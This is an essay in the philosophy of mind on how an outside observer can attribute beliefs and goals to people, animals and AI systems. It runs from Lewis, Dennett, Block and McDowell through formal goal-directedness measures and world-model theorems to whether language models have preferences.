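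Lewis thinks the platitudes also define what belief and desire are. Whatever states of Karl's fit them well enough count as his beliefs and desires. The claim that almost every human being has such states is then empirical, and very well confirmed. Nobody has confirmed the same thing about bees or neural networks, so they might have no states that fit, and therefore no beliefs.

The interpreter starts without knowing how Karl's concepts relate to the world. From P she learns that rain causes a certain state of his brain, but not that the state involves a concept, let alone the concept of rain. So she doesn't have the kind of outline of his concepts that McDowell objected to. She has a theory she picked up among human beings, and her success depends on how widely that theory applies.

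### Six constraints

The theory of persons supplies six constraints on the answer. One is the principle of charity, under which Karl should believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire. Lewis prefers a version that allows for Karl's different life over a crude one that would give him all the opinions of us, his interpreters. There must be a single way of learning from evidence that would lead from our experience to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's experience to roughly the beliefs we attribute to him. Similarly, some common set of basic values must yield our desires when combined with our beliefs, and Karl's desires when combined with his.

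If everyone Karl trusts has told him that whales are fish, the interpreter should expect him to believe it. But she can't say that whenever he stands in the rain, he believes the sun is shining, because no sensible way of learning would lead him to that belief. Lewis asks for only an approximate fit, since a person's upbringing can change how he learns and what he likes; Karl may, for example, have acquired a taste for raw eel.

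Under the rationalization principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for the way his body moves. Lewis spells this out with decision theory, in which an action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Say Karl takes an umbrella, and the interpreter supposes that he values getting wet at 0, staying dry without an umbrella at 10, and carrying an umbrella in any weather at 8. If his confidence in rain is *r*, leaving the umbrella behind has an expected utility of 10(1 − *r*). Taking it is better only if 8 is greater than 10(1 − *r*), so *r* must be above 0.2.

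The principle therefore rules out an interpretation on which Karl has these desires and is only 10 per cent confident of rain. It would allow 10 per cent if he hardly minded carrying an umbrella and valued doing so at 9.5. The interpreter can test beliefs and desires against behaviour only in combination, and so also needs charity. If Karl has just seen black clouds, he ought to be more than 10 per cent confident of rain.

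The other four constraints concern language:

- Truthfulness requires that Karl and the people he talks to try to speak truly and expect it of each other. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want not to shout it unless there is a lion, and should come to believe there is one when he hears it. This rules out translating "Ionlay!" as "no lions here" when people run away on hearing it.
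- Generativity requires a grammar that someone could state in finitely many rules, preferably simple and uniform ones. It rules out an endless list of unrelated meanings, one for each sentence.
- Manifestation requires that Karl's beliefs, as he would put them, normally show in what he is disposed to say. It rules out a Karl who constantly says things he disbelieves and has no motive to deceive anyone.
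- The triangle principle requires the two lists to match. If Karl's sentence and ours have the same truth condition, he can't be nearly certain of the proposition in Pig Latin and doubtful of it in English.

Lewis also disagrees with Davidson about where to begin. Davidson starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, which Lewis thinks puts too much weight on language. Lewis would first use Karl's life history and all his behaviour to settle his beliefs and desires, treating speech as just more behaviour, and only then ask what his words mean. The language constraints apply at this second stage, which a dog never reaches, but the interpreter could still complete the first. So Lewis can attribute beliefs to creatures that, on Davidson's view, have none.

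### From Karl to a computer

Chalmers starts from the computational facts about an AI system instead of the physical facts about Karl, and asks what propositional attitudes the system has. Lewis could treat his interpreter as a fiction because nobody will ever have a complete record of a human being. Engineers can come close to a complete record of an artificial network, because they can read every weight and activation and rerun the network on a different input to see what it would have done.

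Chalmers's goal is what he calls thought logging, in which one system would take in the facts about another and print a running list of the other's attitudes. For a chess program, the list might include the goal of winning, 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win, and a resulting aim to make that move. A better log would also show which attitudes were the reasons for others. Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

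No log could list all of a system's attitudes. A system that believes it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Paris is in France, and so on without end, so the log would have to be limited to active or important attitudes. Mathematicians have also proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a system's attitudes sometimes depended on whether a program stops, we might be unable to determine some of them.

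The larger gap is in the theory. Lewis could rely on platitudes about persons because Karl is a person. An engineer who asked what a chess program ought to want, given its place in the world, would have much less common sense to draw on. Chalmers looks instead to theories of what fixes content, none of which is complete, and adds relevant facts about the environment to the computational facts. Dennett's coin detector shows why Chalmers might need the environmental facts, since its internal workings are the same in New York and Panama.

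### Dennett's three stances

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts with how we predict what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts this from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. This should always work in principle, but it is usually far too laborious. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed. For example, almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if somebody has filled the clock with liquid helium, it may not work as designed, and we have to return to the physical stance to predict what it will do.

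The intentional stance is useful when even the design is too complicated to follow. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever would further its goals if its beliefs were true. Dennett's rule of thumb is to assume that the system believes all the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. Attributing a false belief requires a specific explanation of how it arose. A man may believe there is a snake on the barstool because he seems to see one, but he is right that he is in a bar with a stool in front of him.

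Dennett warns against expecting beliefs to be as exact as the sentences people use to report them. Speech often makes people more specific than they were before they spoke. In his example, a customer orders some baked beans and the waiter asks how many. The customer need not have wanted any particular number. Likewise, the belief Malcolm's dog has about where the cat went may not be exact enough to settle between "the oak" and "the oldest tree in sight". If so, our failure to choose between the two phrases doesn't show that the dog has no belief.

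Dennett concludes that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. He applies the strategy to clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician told him always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking another. Lightning supports only a handful of such predictions, so it would hardly meet his condition about quantity, but he doesn't draw a sharp line where belief begins.

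### What the Martians miss

If attributing beliefs is only a way to predict behavior, an observer who could predict perfectly without doing so would have no use for it. Dennett imagines such observers in a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*. His Martians see a stock exchange as vast clouds of subatomic particles. They know enough physics to predict, days ahead, which ink marks will appear on the tape under the closing Dow Jones average, without ever thinking of anyone as wanting to buy or sell. The example raises the question of whether the brokers have beliefs only relative to observers who can't do the physics.

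Dennett says no, because the Martians would miss something real. Suppose they predict every movement of a broker's lips as she orders five hundred shares. She could have placed the same order by email or sent a colleague to do it. The particles would have moved differently, but the market would have reacted in much the same way. The Martians could calculate each case separately and never notice what the cases have in common.

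*Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) explains what makes such a pattern real. Dennett prints a picture of 900 black and white dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. Someone could send the picture to a friend by listing the colour of every dot, which would take 900 bits (a bit is one yes-or-no answer), but the rule would be much shorter to send. Dennett holds that a pattern exists in some data if a description of the data can be shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

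The pattern can survive a lot of noise. If 1 per cent of the dots have the wrong colour, the sender can give the rule and then list nine exceptions. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so the exceptions add about 90 bits. At 10 per cent noise, listing ninety exceptions this way would use up the whole saving, but a more efficient code does better. Even with a quarter of the dots wrong, the best code needs only about 730 bits for the exceptions. At 50 per cent noise, the bars have gone and no code can save any bits.

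Calling the picture "Fred" and sending the name doesn't count as shortening it. A fair code must be able to send any picture of 900 dots, and there are so many that the names would have to be as long as the lists. Whether data can be shortened is therefore not just a matter of taste, but noticing that they can be takes the right eyes or the right idea. If someone rewrote a noisy picture as a string of digits in base 16, the bars would still be there, but hardly anyone would spot them. Dennett adds that creatures with other senses or interests might easily see patterns that we miss.

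The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is an example closer to minds. It runs on a grid of cells, each on or off. At every tick, a cell will be on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise will be off. Nothing is hidden, and anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid's whole future without error. Yet people who watch the grid soon start talking about "gliders", small groups of five cells that seem to crawl diagonally across it, and about "eaters" that destroy them.

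In principle, someone could build a general-purpose computer out of such parts, on a grid of about ten trillion cells, and have it play chess against itself. From far enough away it would look like a hazy glow. An observer who applied Conway's rule cell by cell would always predict the grid correctly, but might never suspect that she was looking at chess. An observer who guessed that it was chess could work out the likely next move in her head, though she would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray debris might break the machine. Dennett thinks we make the same trade-off when we attribute beliefs to people, accepting a few errors to save an enormous amount of effort.

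This is a good answer to the charge that whether something has beliefs depends only on the observer. But the test of shortness doesn't distinguish patterns of belief from other real patterns, since the orbits of the planets also have a short description. Dennett relies on the idea of a rational agent to pick out the right ones, and the observer must already have that idea.

### Whether the inside matters

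Lewis and Dennett both start from facts open to anyone, but they disagree about how much the facts inside the head matter. Jerry Fodor thought beliefs were real only if the pattern we see in behaviour was also in the brain, as something like sentences in an inner language. Dennett disagrees, and he shows why by making bars of dots by another method. He scatters black dots more thickly in some places than others, then repeatedly lets small groups of neighbouring dots take the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp edges appear, although the method uses no rule about tens. A careful observer could tell these pictures from the earlier ones, but for many purposes it would be reasonable to describe both as bars. Likewise, Dennett thinks two people can both believe that it is raining even if what happens in their brains is very different.

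Lewis's position is harder to determine. P includes everything in Karl's head, but the six constraints of 1974 concern only what happens to him, what he does and what he would say. His internal states become important in Lewis's *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983). There Lewis wants a scheme that assigns beliefs to any creature of Karl's kind based on its physical state, preferably by identifying particular beliefs with particular parts of that state. The best scheme works best across the whole kind, even if it works badly for one member.

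Lewis illustrates this with a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In a normal 58C, a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. Suppose a faulty 58C can enter this state, but the state doesn't have its usual effects. Lewis says the faulty machine still stores the number, because that is what the state is for in a 58C. In the same way, Karl might believe he is a fool although nothing he does would suggest it. Someone who attributed to Karl only the beliefs that best predict his own behaviour would miss this one.

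Lewis admits that it may be unclear which kind a creature belongs to. He even allows that human brains may differ so much that Karl's kind includes only Karl and versions of him that might have existed. An observer who met a single alien would have the same difficulty, since she would have no other members of its species to compare it with.

### Block's table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that no pattern of behaviour is enough for intelligence, by which he means having thoughts at all. He first strengthens the opposing view by removing its reliance on human judges, who are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's two-hundred-line program imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words like "father" and replying with stock questions, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore supposes that intelligence is the capacity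 to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say, whether or not a judge is convinced.

He then describes a machine that would have this capacity. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When someone types a remark, all the machine does is find a stored conversation that begins with exactly what the two sides have typed so far and print the next line. Block concludes that the machine has no thoughts, and that any intelligence in its answers belongs to its programmers.

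The machine couldn't exist, because even if a person could choose each remark from only a million possibilities, twenty remarks could go 10¹²⁰ ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A follower of Dennett can therefore say that anything we actually meet that holds up under open-ended questioning must be working its answers out. That seems true, and it makes good behaviour good evidence of thought. But if behaviour is convincing only because we can infer how the machine produces it, then how the machine produces it matters, as Block argued.

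A different reply, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, is that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. One could support this by asking the machine whether it is raining outside. It has no window and its programmers finished the table long ago, so its answer can't depend on the current weather. But someone could extend the table to cover everything a body might see and hear. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, discusses such an example from Christopher Peacocke. A computer on Mars controls a human body with no brain, using a vast list of what a typical person would do given any past history and present stimulation. Peacocke says that the body has no beliefs. Byrne finds this debatable, and thinks it should make no difference if someone shrank the computer and put it inside the skull.

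Byrne also points out that an interpreter can use such discoveries. She can know everything about a creature's insides as long as nobody tells her its thoughts in advance. Lewis's P already includes the table, and an engineer following Chalmers would find it at once. The table would also do badly on Lewis's 1983 scheme. A person's belief that it is raining is a state that combines with many different desires, leading her to fetch an umbrella on one day and cancel a picnic on another. The machine has only its place in the table, and no part of it seems to combine with different desires in this way.

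Block's argument therefore counts against the claim that successful prediction is all there is to belief, but not against outside-in attribution. Accepting it doesn't require prejudice against unfamiliar minds either. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films but process sentences differently than we do, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

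### McDowell against functionalism

Examining a system's internal workings does not answer McDowell. In "Functionalism and Anomalous Monism" (1985), he argues against the functionalist view that a belief is whatever state plays a certain causal role. He distinguishes two ways of making something intelligible. One can show that it is an instance of what generally tends to happen, as a meteorologist does when explaining a storm, or that it is at least roughly as it rationally ought to be. McDowell holds that belief and desire belong to explanations that show what is reasonable, and that no account of what tends to happen could replace these explanations.

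Suppose Karl believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining the street is wet. A functionalist might say that these two states tend to cause the belief that the street is wet. Then Karl looks out and the street is dry. He ought to give up a belief, but which one depends on how good his view is, whether someone has put up an awning, and anything else he knows. It is hard to see how anyone could list all the right revisions in advance. Karl may also be prone to bad reasoning. A description of how his states actually affect each other would include both his blunders and his good inferences, without distinguishing them. And McDowell thinks that any conception of what reason requires is open to correction, so a list that seemed complete today might turn out to be wrong.

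McDowell is developing an idea of Davidson's. Rawling explains that Davidson thought we cannot reduce concepts like belief and meaning to concepts of another kind, and that he tried to clarify them through their relations to each other and to the evidence for applying them.

Lewis can accept much of this. His constraints contain words like "ought" and "good reasons", and he grants that the interpreter doesn't find these in the physics. He says that she has to use her own opinion about what Karl ought to believe, and asks whether it would be better to use an opinion she doesn't hold. He also accepts both that the physical facts determine what Karl believes and that someone could state Karl's beliefs in the language of physics, but he says that the first claim doesn't imply the second.

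McDowell's argument, if it works, defeats the second claim. It also gives us reason to doubt that anyone could write down the theory of persons once and for all and have a machine apply it. But it doesn't show that two physically identical Karls could differ in their beliefs. Lewis's basic assumption can be true even if no formula could replace the interpreter's judgement. In the same way, two identical paintings must be equally beautiful although no one has a formula for beauty.

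### Whose concepts the answer uses

The interpreter writes her first list of Karl's beliefs in her own language, so she has to use her own concept of rain to describe his beliefs about rain. This raises the question of whether she is still interpreting him from the outside.

Accounts of belief that appeal to an interpreter differ in whether the interpreter's judgment is part of what makes an attribution true. Byrne reads Dennett and Davidson as holding that a person believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would say so. Such an account can't explain belief from scratch, because what the interpreter would say depends on what she herself believes. Byrne doesn't count Lewis as holding this view, because Lewis uses the interpreter only to illustrate a relation between facts and could state his account without one.

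*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* argues that an interpreter's own abilities and interests shouldn't limit what a creature can believe. Bees can perceive ultraviolet colours, for instance, which we can study with physics, as von Frisch studied polarised light. Nor should we describe what a lion cares about in terms of what *we* care about. But the paper also argues that even an all-knowing interpreter would need ideas, such as truth, that the natural sciences don't supply. She would need them because she is an agent who wants to know how things are, and any other agent would need them too.

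So an attribution can rest on evidence gathered from outside even when its wording is not from outside. Lewis's interpreter collects P without assuming any of Karl's thoughts, and she reaches her result from the record, without ever spending time with him. McDowell would say that she stops looking at him from sideways on once she uses her concept of rain to state that result, and that seems right.

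Her words can also attribute more to Karl than his thought contains. Lewis discusses Saul Kripke's fictional character Pierre, who has heard that a city called "Londres" is pretty. People naturally report that Pierre believes London is pretty. But if the "Londres" he had heard of had been Bristol, everything in his head could have been the same, and people would have reported a belief about Bristol instead. Lewis therefore wants the interpreter's list to describe only the belief that guides Pierre's behaviour, something like "the city I have heard of as 'Londres' is pretty".

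Sometimes an observer may have no suitable words for a thought. Lewis says in a footnote that he assumes, perhaps falsely, that our languages can describe all the complicated shapes and tunes that may figure in Karl's thoughts. Chalmers expects that a thought log for an AI system may need new notation for propositions that neither we nor the system can express. Until someone devised the notation, the log could list a state with such content only by number, along with its causes and effects.

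## Testing an attribution by the behaviour it predicts

Dennett counts a system as a believer if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, but he gave no procedure for scoring an attribution to a particular animal or machine. Computer scientists have since proposed several procedures, most of which compare how probable the system's behaviour is if it has a given goal with how probable it is under a rival description.

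Suppose a walker moves around a large grid one square at a time, north, south, east or west. An observer suspects it is heading for one of 25 marked squares, and she has no reason to favour any of them. She watches ten moves, and each is the single best step towards the same marked square.

She compares two hypotheses. The first is that the walker has one of the 25 goals and takes the best step 90 per cent of the time. The second is that it picks a direction at random.

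- Random motion gives these ten moves a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million.
- The goal hypothesis gives them 1/25 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.014. The other 24 goals would make these moves very unlikely, so she can ignore them.

The moves therefore favour the goal hypothesis by about 14,600 to 1. If she had named the square before the walker set off, the figure would have been about 366,000 to 1. It is 25 times lower because she used the walker's moves to choose which goal to consider. These figures measure only the evidence from the ten moves, and by Bayes' rule she multiplies them by the odds she started with. If she had thought random motion 100 times more likely than goal-seeking, she should now think goal-seeking about 146 times more likely than random motion.

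If all ten moves were north, the walker might have a favourite direction, which it takes 90 per cent of the time. There are four directions, so "mostly go north" starts with a share of 1/4, compared with 1/25 for the marked square. Both hypotheses fit the ten moves equally well, so the habit is about six times as probable as the marked square.

Both hypotheses give each step north towards the square a probability of 0.9, so watching more of these steps won't help the observer choose between them. The observer therefore moves the walker to the far side of the square. If it has the goal, it will probably go south, and if it has the habit, north. Each hypothesis spreads its remaining 10 per cent evenly over the other three directions, so one step south favours the goal by 0.9 to 0.033, or 27 to 1. That step brings the overall odds to about 4 to 1 for the goal, and a second step south brings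 them to about 117 to 1. If the first step had been north, the odds would have been about 169 to 1 for the habit.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, worked out a general version of this comparison. They call a system an agent when the observer describes it by the goal it pursues, and a device when she describes it by a rule that takes inputs to outputs. Anything can be described in both ways, so they ask which description gives the observed behaviour the higher probability. If the observer starts with no preference between the two, the answer is

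*P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)*

Here M_g is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M_d is the same average over all the device rules. Orseau and colleagues average over every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent, whereas the walker example fixed the agent's rate at 90 per cent. With their method, the walker's first ten moves would favour a goal over random motion by about 3,800 to 1.

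They tried this on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device could respond only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move, but this still allowed more than 10¹⁴ fixed rules. The experimenters chose the triangle's moves themselves. The odds below follow from the probabilities that Orseau and colleagues report.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
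|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another | Agent, if goals can change | 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

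The third row shows that an agent can be quite clumsy. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so a device would hardly have got there even by the long route.

The observer would be practically certain that the triangle that changed course was an agent if her hypotheses included agents that could occasionally switch goals. But if she assumed that an agent keeps one goal throughout, the same moves favoured a device by about a trillion to 1.

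In the last row, both descriptions predict the 100 moves less well than rolling a fair four-sided die for each move would have. This kind of comparison shows only which of the tested descriptions is better, and the observer has to come up with the descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues also consider AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It contains a network that can choose strong moves without looking ahead, which makes the network a purely reactive device. Describing the network fully as a device would take an enormous list of numbers, but describing it as wanting to win at Go takes only a few words. They regard a thermostat as borderline, because "if it is cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature".

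### How much a goal helps to predict

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better an observer predicts a system's behaviour by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. Their method does not use the list of devices. Their example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time.

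The observer first states the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A real mouse may be better or worse at getting cheese, so she needs a prediction for every level of skill. For each level, she takes the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that she doesn't build in any assumption beyond the goal and the skill. With a single decision, this behaviour gives each action a probability proportional to

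*exp(β × expected utility of the action)*

When β is 0 the mouse moves at random, and when β is very large it almost always goes to the cheese. The observer uses the β that best predicts what the mouse actually does. The score, which MacDermott and colleagues call maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

*MEG = average of [ln(probability the goal model gave to the action taken) − ln(1 / number of possible actions)]*

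The score for a series of decisions is the sum of the scores for each decision. The best prediction for the mouse is an 80 per cent chance of going towards the cheese, which gives an average log probability of −0.50. A blind guess between left and right gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the cheese predicts its movements equally well. A mouse whose movements made no difference to whether it got the cheese would score 0.

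They then tested policies, or rules for choosing actions, in a four-by-ten grid with a goal square in one corner, a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the walker towards the cliff. They replaced more and more of a good policy's moves with random ones. When they used an algorithm to search for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score fell from 26.1 with 10 per cent random moves to 0.09 with 90 per cent.

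In another experiment they enlarged the goal from one square to four and used an optimal policy for each size. The score for the intended goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since reaching a bigger target is less impressive, but the score for the best utility function the algorithm could find stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always went to the nearest of the goal squares, so a narrower goal, made up of only the squares it went to, predicted its behaviour better than the designers' goal did. An observer who relied on this measure would therefore attribute the narrower goal. The label on Lucie's credit score raised the same difficulty, since a system's intended purpose may not be the best description of it.

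MacDermott and colleagues point out that the score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer measures. If she allows utility functions over the system's own actions, any system that behaves in a fixed way will get the maximum score, because it might want to do exactly what it does. They note that measuring a language model's goals with respect to the text it produces would tell us little for this reason. If the observer leaves out the outcome the system cares about, the score may be far too low, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goals.

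*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition, along with attempts to find goals inside a system, and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Two observers who measure different outcomes may indeed give the same mouse different scores. But once they agree on the outcomes and the possible goals, they will both get 0.19 for the cheese. The score is relative to their choice of description, but it isn't a matter of taste, because they can test that choice by moving the cheese somewhere new and seeing whose predictions hold up.

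### Predictions about new situations

Watching the walker go north ten times gave the observer no evidence about what it would do on the other side of the square. The same problem arises on a much larger scale for anyone predicting what an AI system will do in untested circumstances.

The blog post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) defends a view like Dennett's, that calling something an agent means saying that the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in the comments that this view couldn't support an argument that an AI system will do something catastrophic. Even if the intentional stance has predicted the system well in every case so far, none of those cases was a catastrophe. He asked why the predictions should continue to work, and said an answer would need something else, such as details of the mechanism or of how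 training shapes such systems.

jbkjr answered that we can demand a description that works in new cases too. To find one, we would have to make assumptions about how the system works, but these would explain why the intentional stance succeeds and wouldn't replace it. Shah agreed. Their exchange leaves Dennett's account standing as an account of what we mean by an agent, but it also shows that a record of past success supports a prediction only as far as we have reason to think that the new case resembles the old ones.

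MEG has this weakness as well, because it scores behaviour only in the situations the system actually encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may lead to different parts of the grid and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the environment could distinguish true goals from those that only happen to fit the behaviour. The observer did this when she moved the walker. It worked because the two hypotheses predicted different next destinations, and because she had already thought of both.

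### Recovering a world model from choices

So far the observer has known how the world works and has tried to find the agent's goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reverse the problem in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that an observer who can give an agent goals and see what it chooses can work out how the agent's environment behaves. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability *P* that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, for every combination of *s*, *a* and *s′*.

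The theorem has these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any of them to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent has at least two actions, always knows which state it is in, and doesn't choose at random.
- Goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach this state eventually" or "be in that state at the next step", or a choice between such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
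- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

If these hold and *n* is greater than 1, then the observer can calculate every probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

*√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]*

The method uses either-or goals. Say a robot can pull a lever that opens a door 30 per cent of the time, and the door closes again after each pull. The observer, who doesn't know this percentage, tells the robot that it can succeed in two ways. It can ring a bell and then pull the lever 100 times with the door opening at most *k* times, or it can flash a light and then pull the lever 100 times with the door opening more than *k* times. The robot has to ring or flash before it pulls, so its first action shows which outcome it is set up to treat as more likely.

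When *k* is 29, a perfect robot will flash the light, because the door has a 54 per cent chance of opening more than 29 times. When *k* is 30, it will ring the bell, because the door has a 55 per cent chance of opening at most 30 times. The observer can try different values of *k*, find where the robot switches, and conclude without seeing the door that it opens on about 30 per cent of pulls.

This goal has a depth of 201, with one sub-goal for the signal and two for each pull. If the robot always does at least 90 per cent as well as it could, her estimate will be off by less than 0.05. Even if it does only half as well as it could, the error will be at most 0.065. With deeper goals she could make the error as small as she liked.

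Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the last assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. But the researchers also proved that even if an agent is perfect at goals that concern only the next step, its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

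The assumption of competence serves the same purpose here as the principle of charity does for Davidson. An observer who sees only an agent's choices can't separate what it expects from what it wants, so she fixes the robot's goal by giving it an instruction and assumes that it is good at carrying it out. This lets her recover the true probabilities of the world, which may differ from what the robot believes. Richens and colleagues explain that she could instead assume that the robot does nearly as well as possible *by its own model of the world*. The same method would then recover that model even if it was wrong, but she would have assumed from the start that the robot had one.

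The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses a model to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense.

### Who supplies the states

The observer in this example already thinks in terms of doors and levers. The theorem takes a list of states as given, and both the goals and the recovered probabilities are stated in terms of that list. She can infer from the robot's choices how often the door opens, but she supplied the distinction between open and closed doors herself.

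The robot's success at goals about open doors doesn't show that it has the concept of an open door, because under the theorem a goal can be *any* set of states. If there are twenty rooms, the robot must be able to head for the rooms with water in them, and also for rooms 3, 7 and 12, which have nothing in common. Success at the second task doesn't show that it has a concept covering just those three rooms, so success at the first doesn't show that it groups rooms by water. As an agent becomes more general, its competence gives less reason to attribute one grouping to it rather than another.

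*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes the role of the description especially clear by extending the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided that δ is less than one half, and to agents that can't fully observe their surroundings. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A robot that couldn't see the door would still have to choose correctly between the bell and the light, and the observer could still work out the door's probability from the robot's choices. After giving its signal, the robot could wander at random until it had pulled the lever often enough, achieving its goal without being able to tell that it had.

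This happens because the goals are about the door, regardless of what the robot can see. Cifuentes points out that an observer could instead state them in terms of the robot's observations. If everything looked the same to the robot, every policy would do equally well at such goals, and a perfect robot wouldn't need to know anything about the world. So whether a perfect robot has to carry information about the door depends on whether the observer states its tasks in terms of the door.

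Like Lewis's interpreter, the observer gets all her evidence from outside the agent and states her result in her own concepts. But she has not discovered how the agent divides up the world, because she gave it her own way of doing so.

### Language models and new names

A language model takes instructions in English, so it is easy to give it goals and ask it what it believes, but it is hard to know what its answers are evidence for. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) considers bibliotechnism, the view that a language model, like a library or a photocopier, passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own.

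Language models write new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald don't think this refutes bibliotechnism. They imagine a simple program that takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another from its records. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but it means something, because the name comes from people who used it for Plato and the grammar comes from a sentence that someone wrote. More generally, they argue that a program can pass on meaning in new sentences if it reliably preserves the right features of the text it learned from.

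New names are harder to explain in this way. Suppose someone asks a language model to write a poem and give it a one-word title that nobody has ever used. The model titles its poem "Pellamoor" and later writes that Pellamoor doesn't rhyme. "Pellamoor" seems to refer to the poem. But nobody in the training data used the word for this poem, so it can't have inherited its reference from them. If the model intended to name the poem "Pellamoor", that intention would fully explain the reference.

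Lederman and Mahowald connect this with interpretivism, which they call interpretationism. They argue that if that view is correct, the way language models use new names is evidence that the models have beliefs, desires and intentions, because the hypothesis that they have these states explains the behaviour well. On that view, the models could have these states without being conscious or intelligent.

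A defender of bibliotechnism could reply that the training data are full of people naming things, and that the model passes on the practice. That would explain why the model uses the name consistently, but not what makes this name refer to this poem. Perhaps the reader makes the connection by taking "Pellamoor" as a name for the eight lines in front of her. Cappelen and Dever have suggested that what a program's new text means depends on what someone could learn by reading it. If that is right, a new name could refer to something even if the program had no intentions. The argument from new names therefore gives interpretivists a reason to attribute attitudes to language models, but it has much less force for anyone else.

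### Answers that change with the prompt

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think nearly every theory of belief and desire requires some combination of these. They are confident that models have the representations, mainly because of what researchers have found inside the networks with probes and other tools. They are much less confident about the dispositions. The models' behaviour in games suggests that they make the kind of plans that beliefs and desires would explain, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't consider this evidence decisive. They say the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them.

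This question matters because the same system may give different answers when a user rewords the prompt (the text the model responds to). Say a chatbot has recommended the train over the plane ten times out of ten. It may prefer trains, but if the user always listed the train first, it may just choose whatever comes first. If each hypothesis, when true, predicts the answer correctly 90 per cent of the time, the ten answers fit both equally well, as ten moves north fitted both the goal and the habit. To tell them apart, the user has to list the plane first. Each time the chatbot still chooses the train, the odds favouring the preference over the habit are multiplied by 9, so three such answers turn even odds into 729 to 1.

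The result might well be mixed. If the chatbot always chose the train when it was listed first, and 60 per cent of the time when it was listed second, it would choose the train 80 per cent of the time overall. It would score 0.19 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the same as the mouse. Letting the utility function depend on position as well could raise the score to nearly 0.36. This would predict the chatbot's choices better, but the attributed goal would be a strange mixture of liking trains and liking whatever comes first. At some point it is more natural to say that the chatbot has a weak preference and a quirk that interferes with it.

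Some changes in a chatbot's answers don't count against its having a preference. If the user says that she gets sick on trains, the chatbot should change its answer. If she tells it to argue for flying, it has a new task. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about systems that follow instructions: an observer can fully see their goal-directedness only by counting the instruction as part of the goal. Orseau and colleagues' triangle also looked like a device until they allowed for a change of goal. So the objection is serious only when answers depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options.

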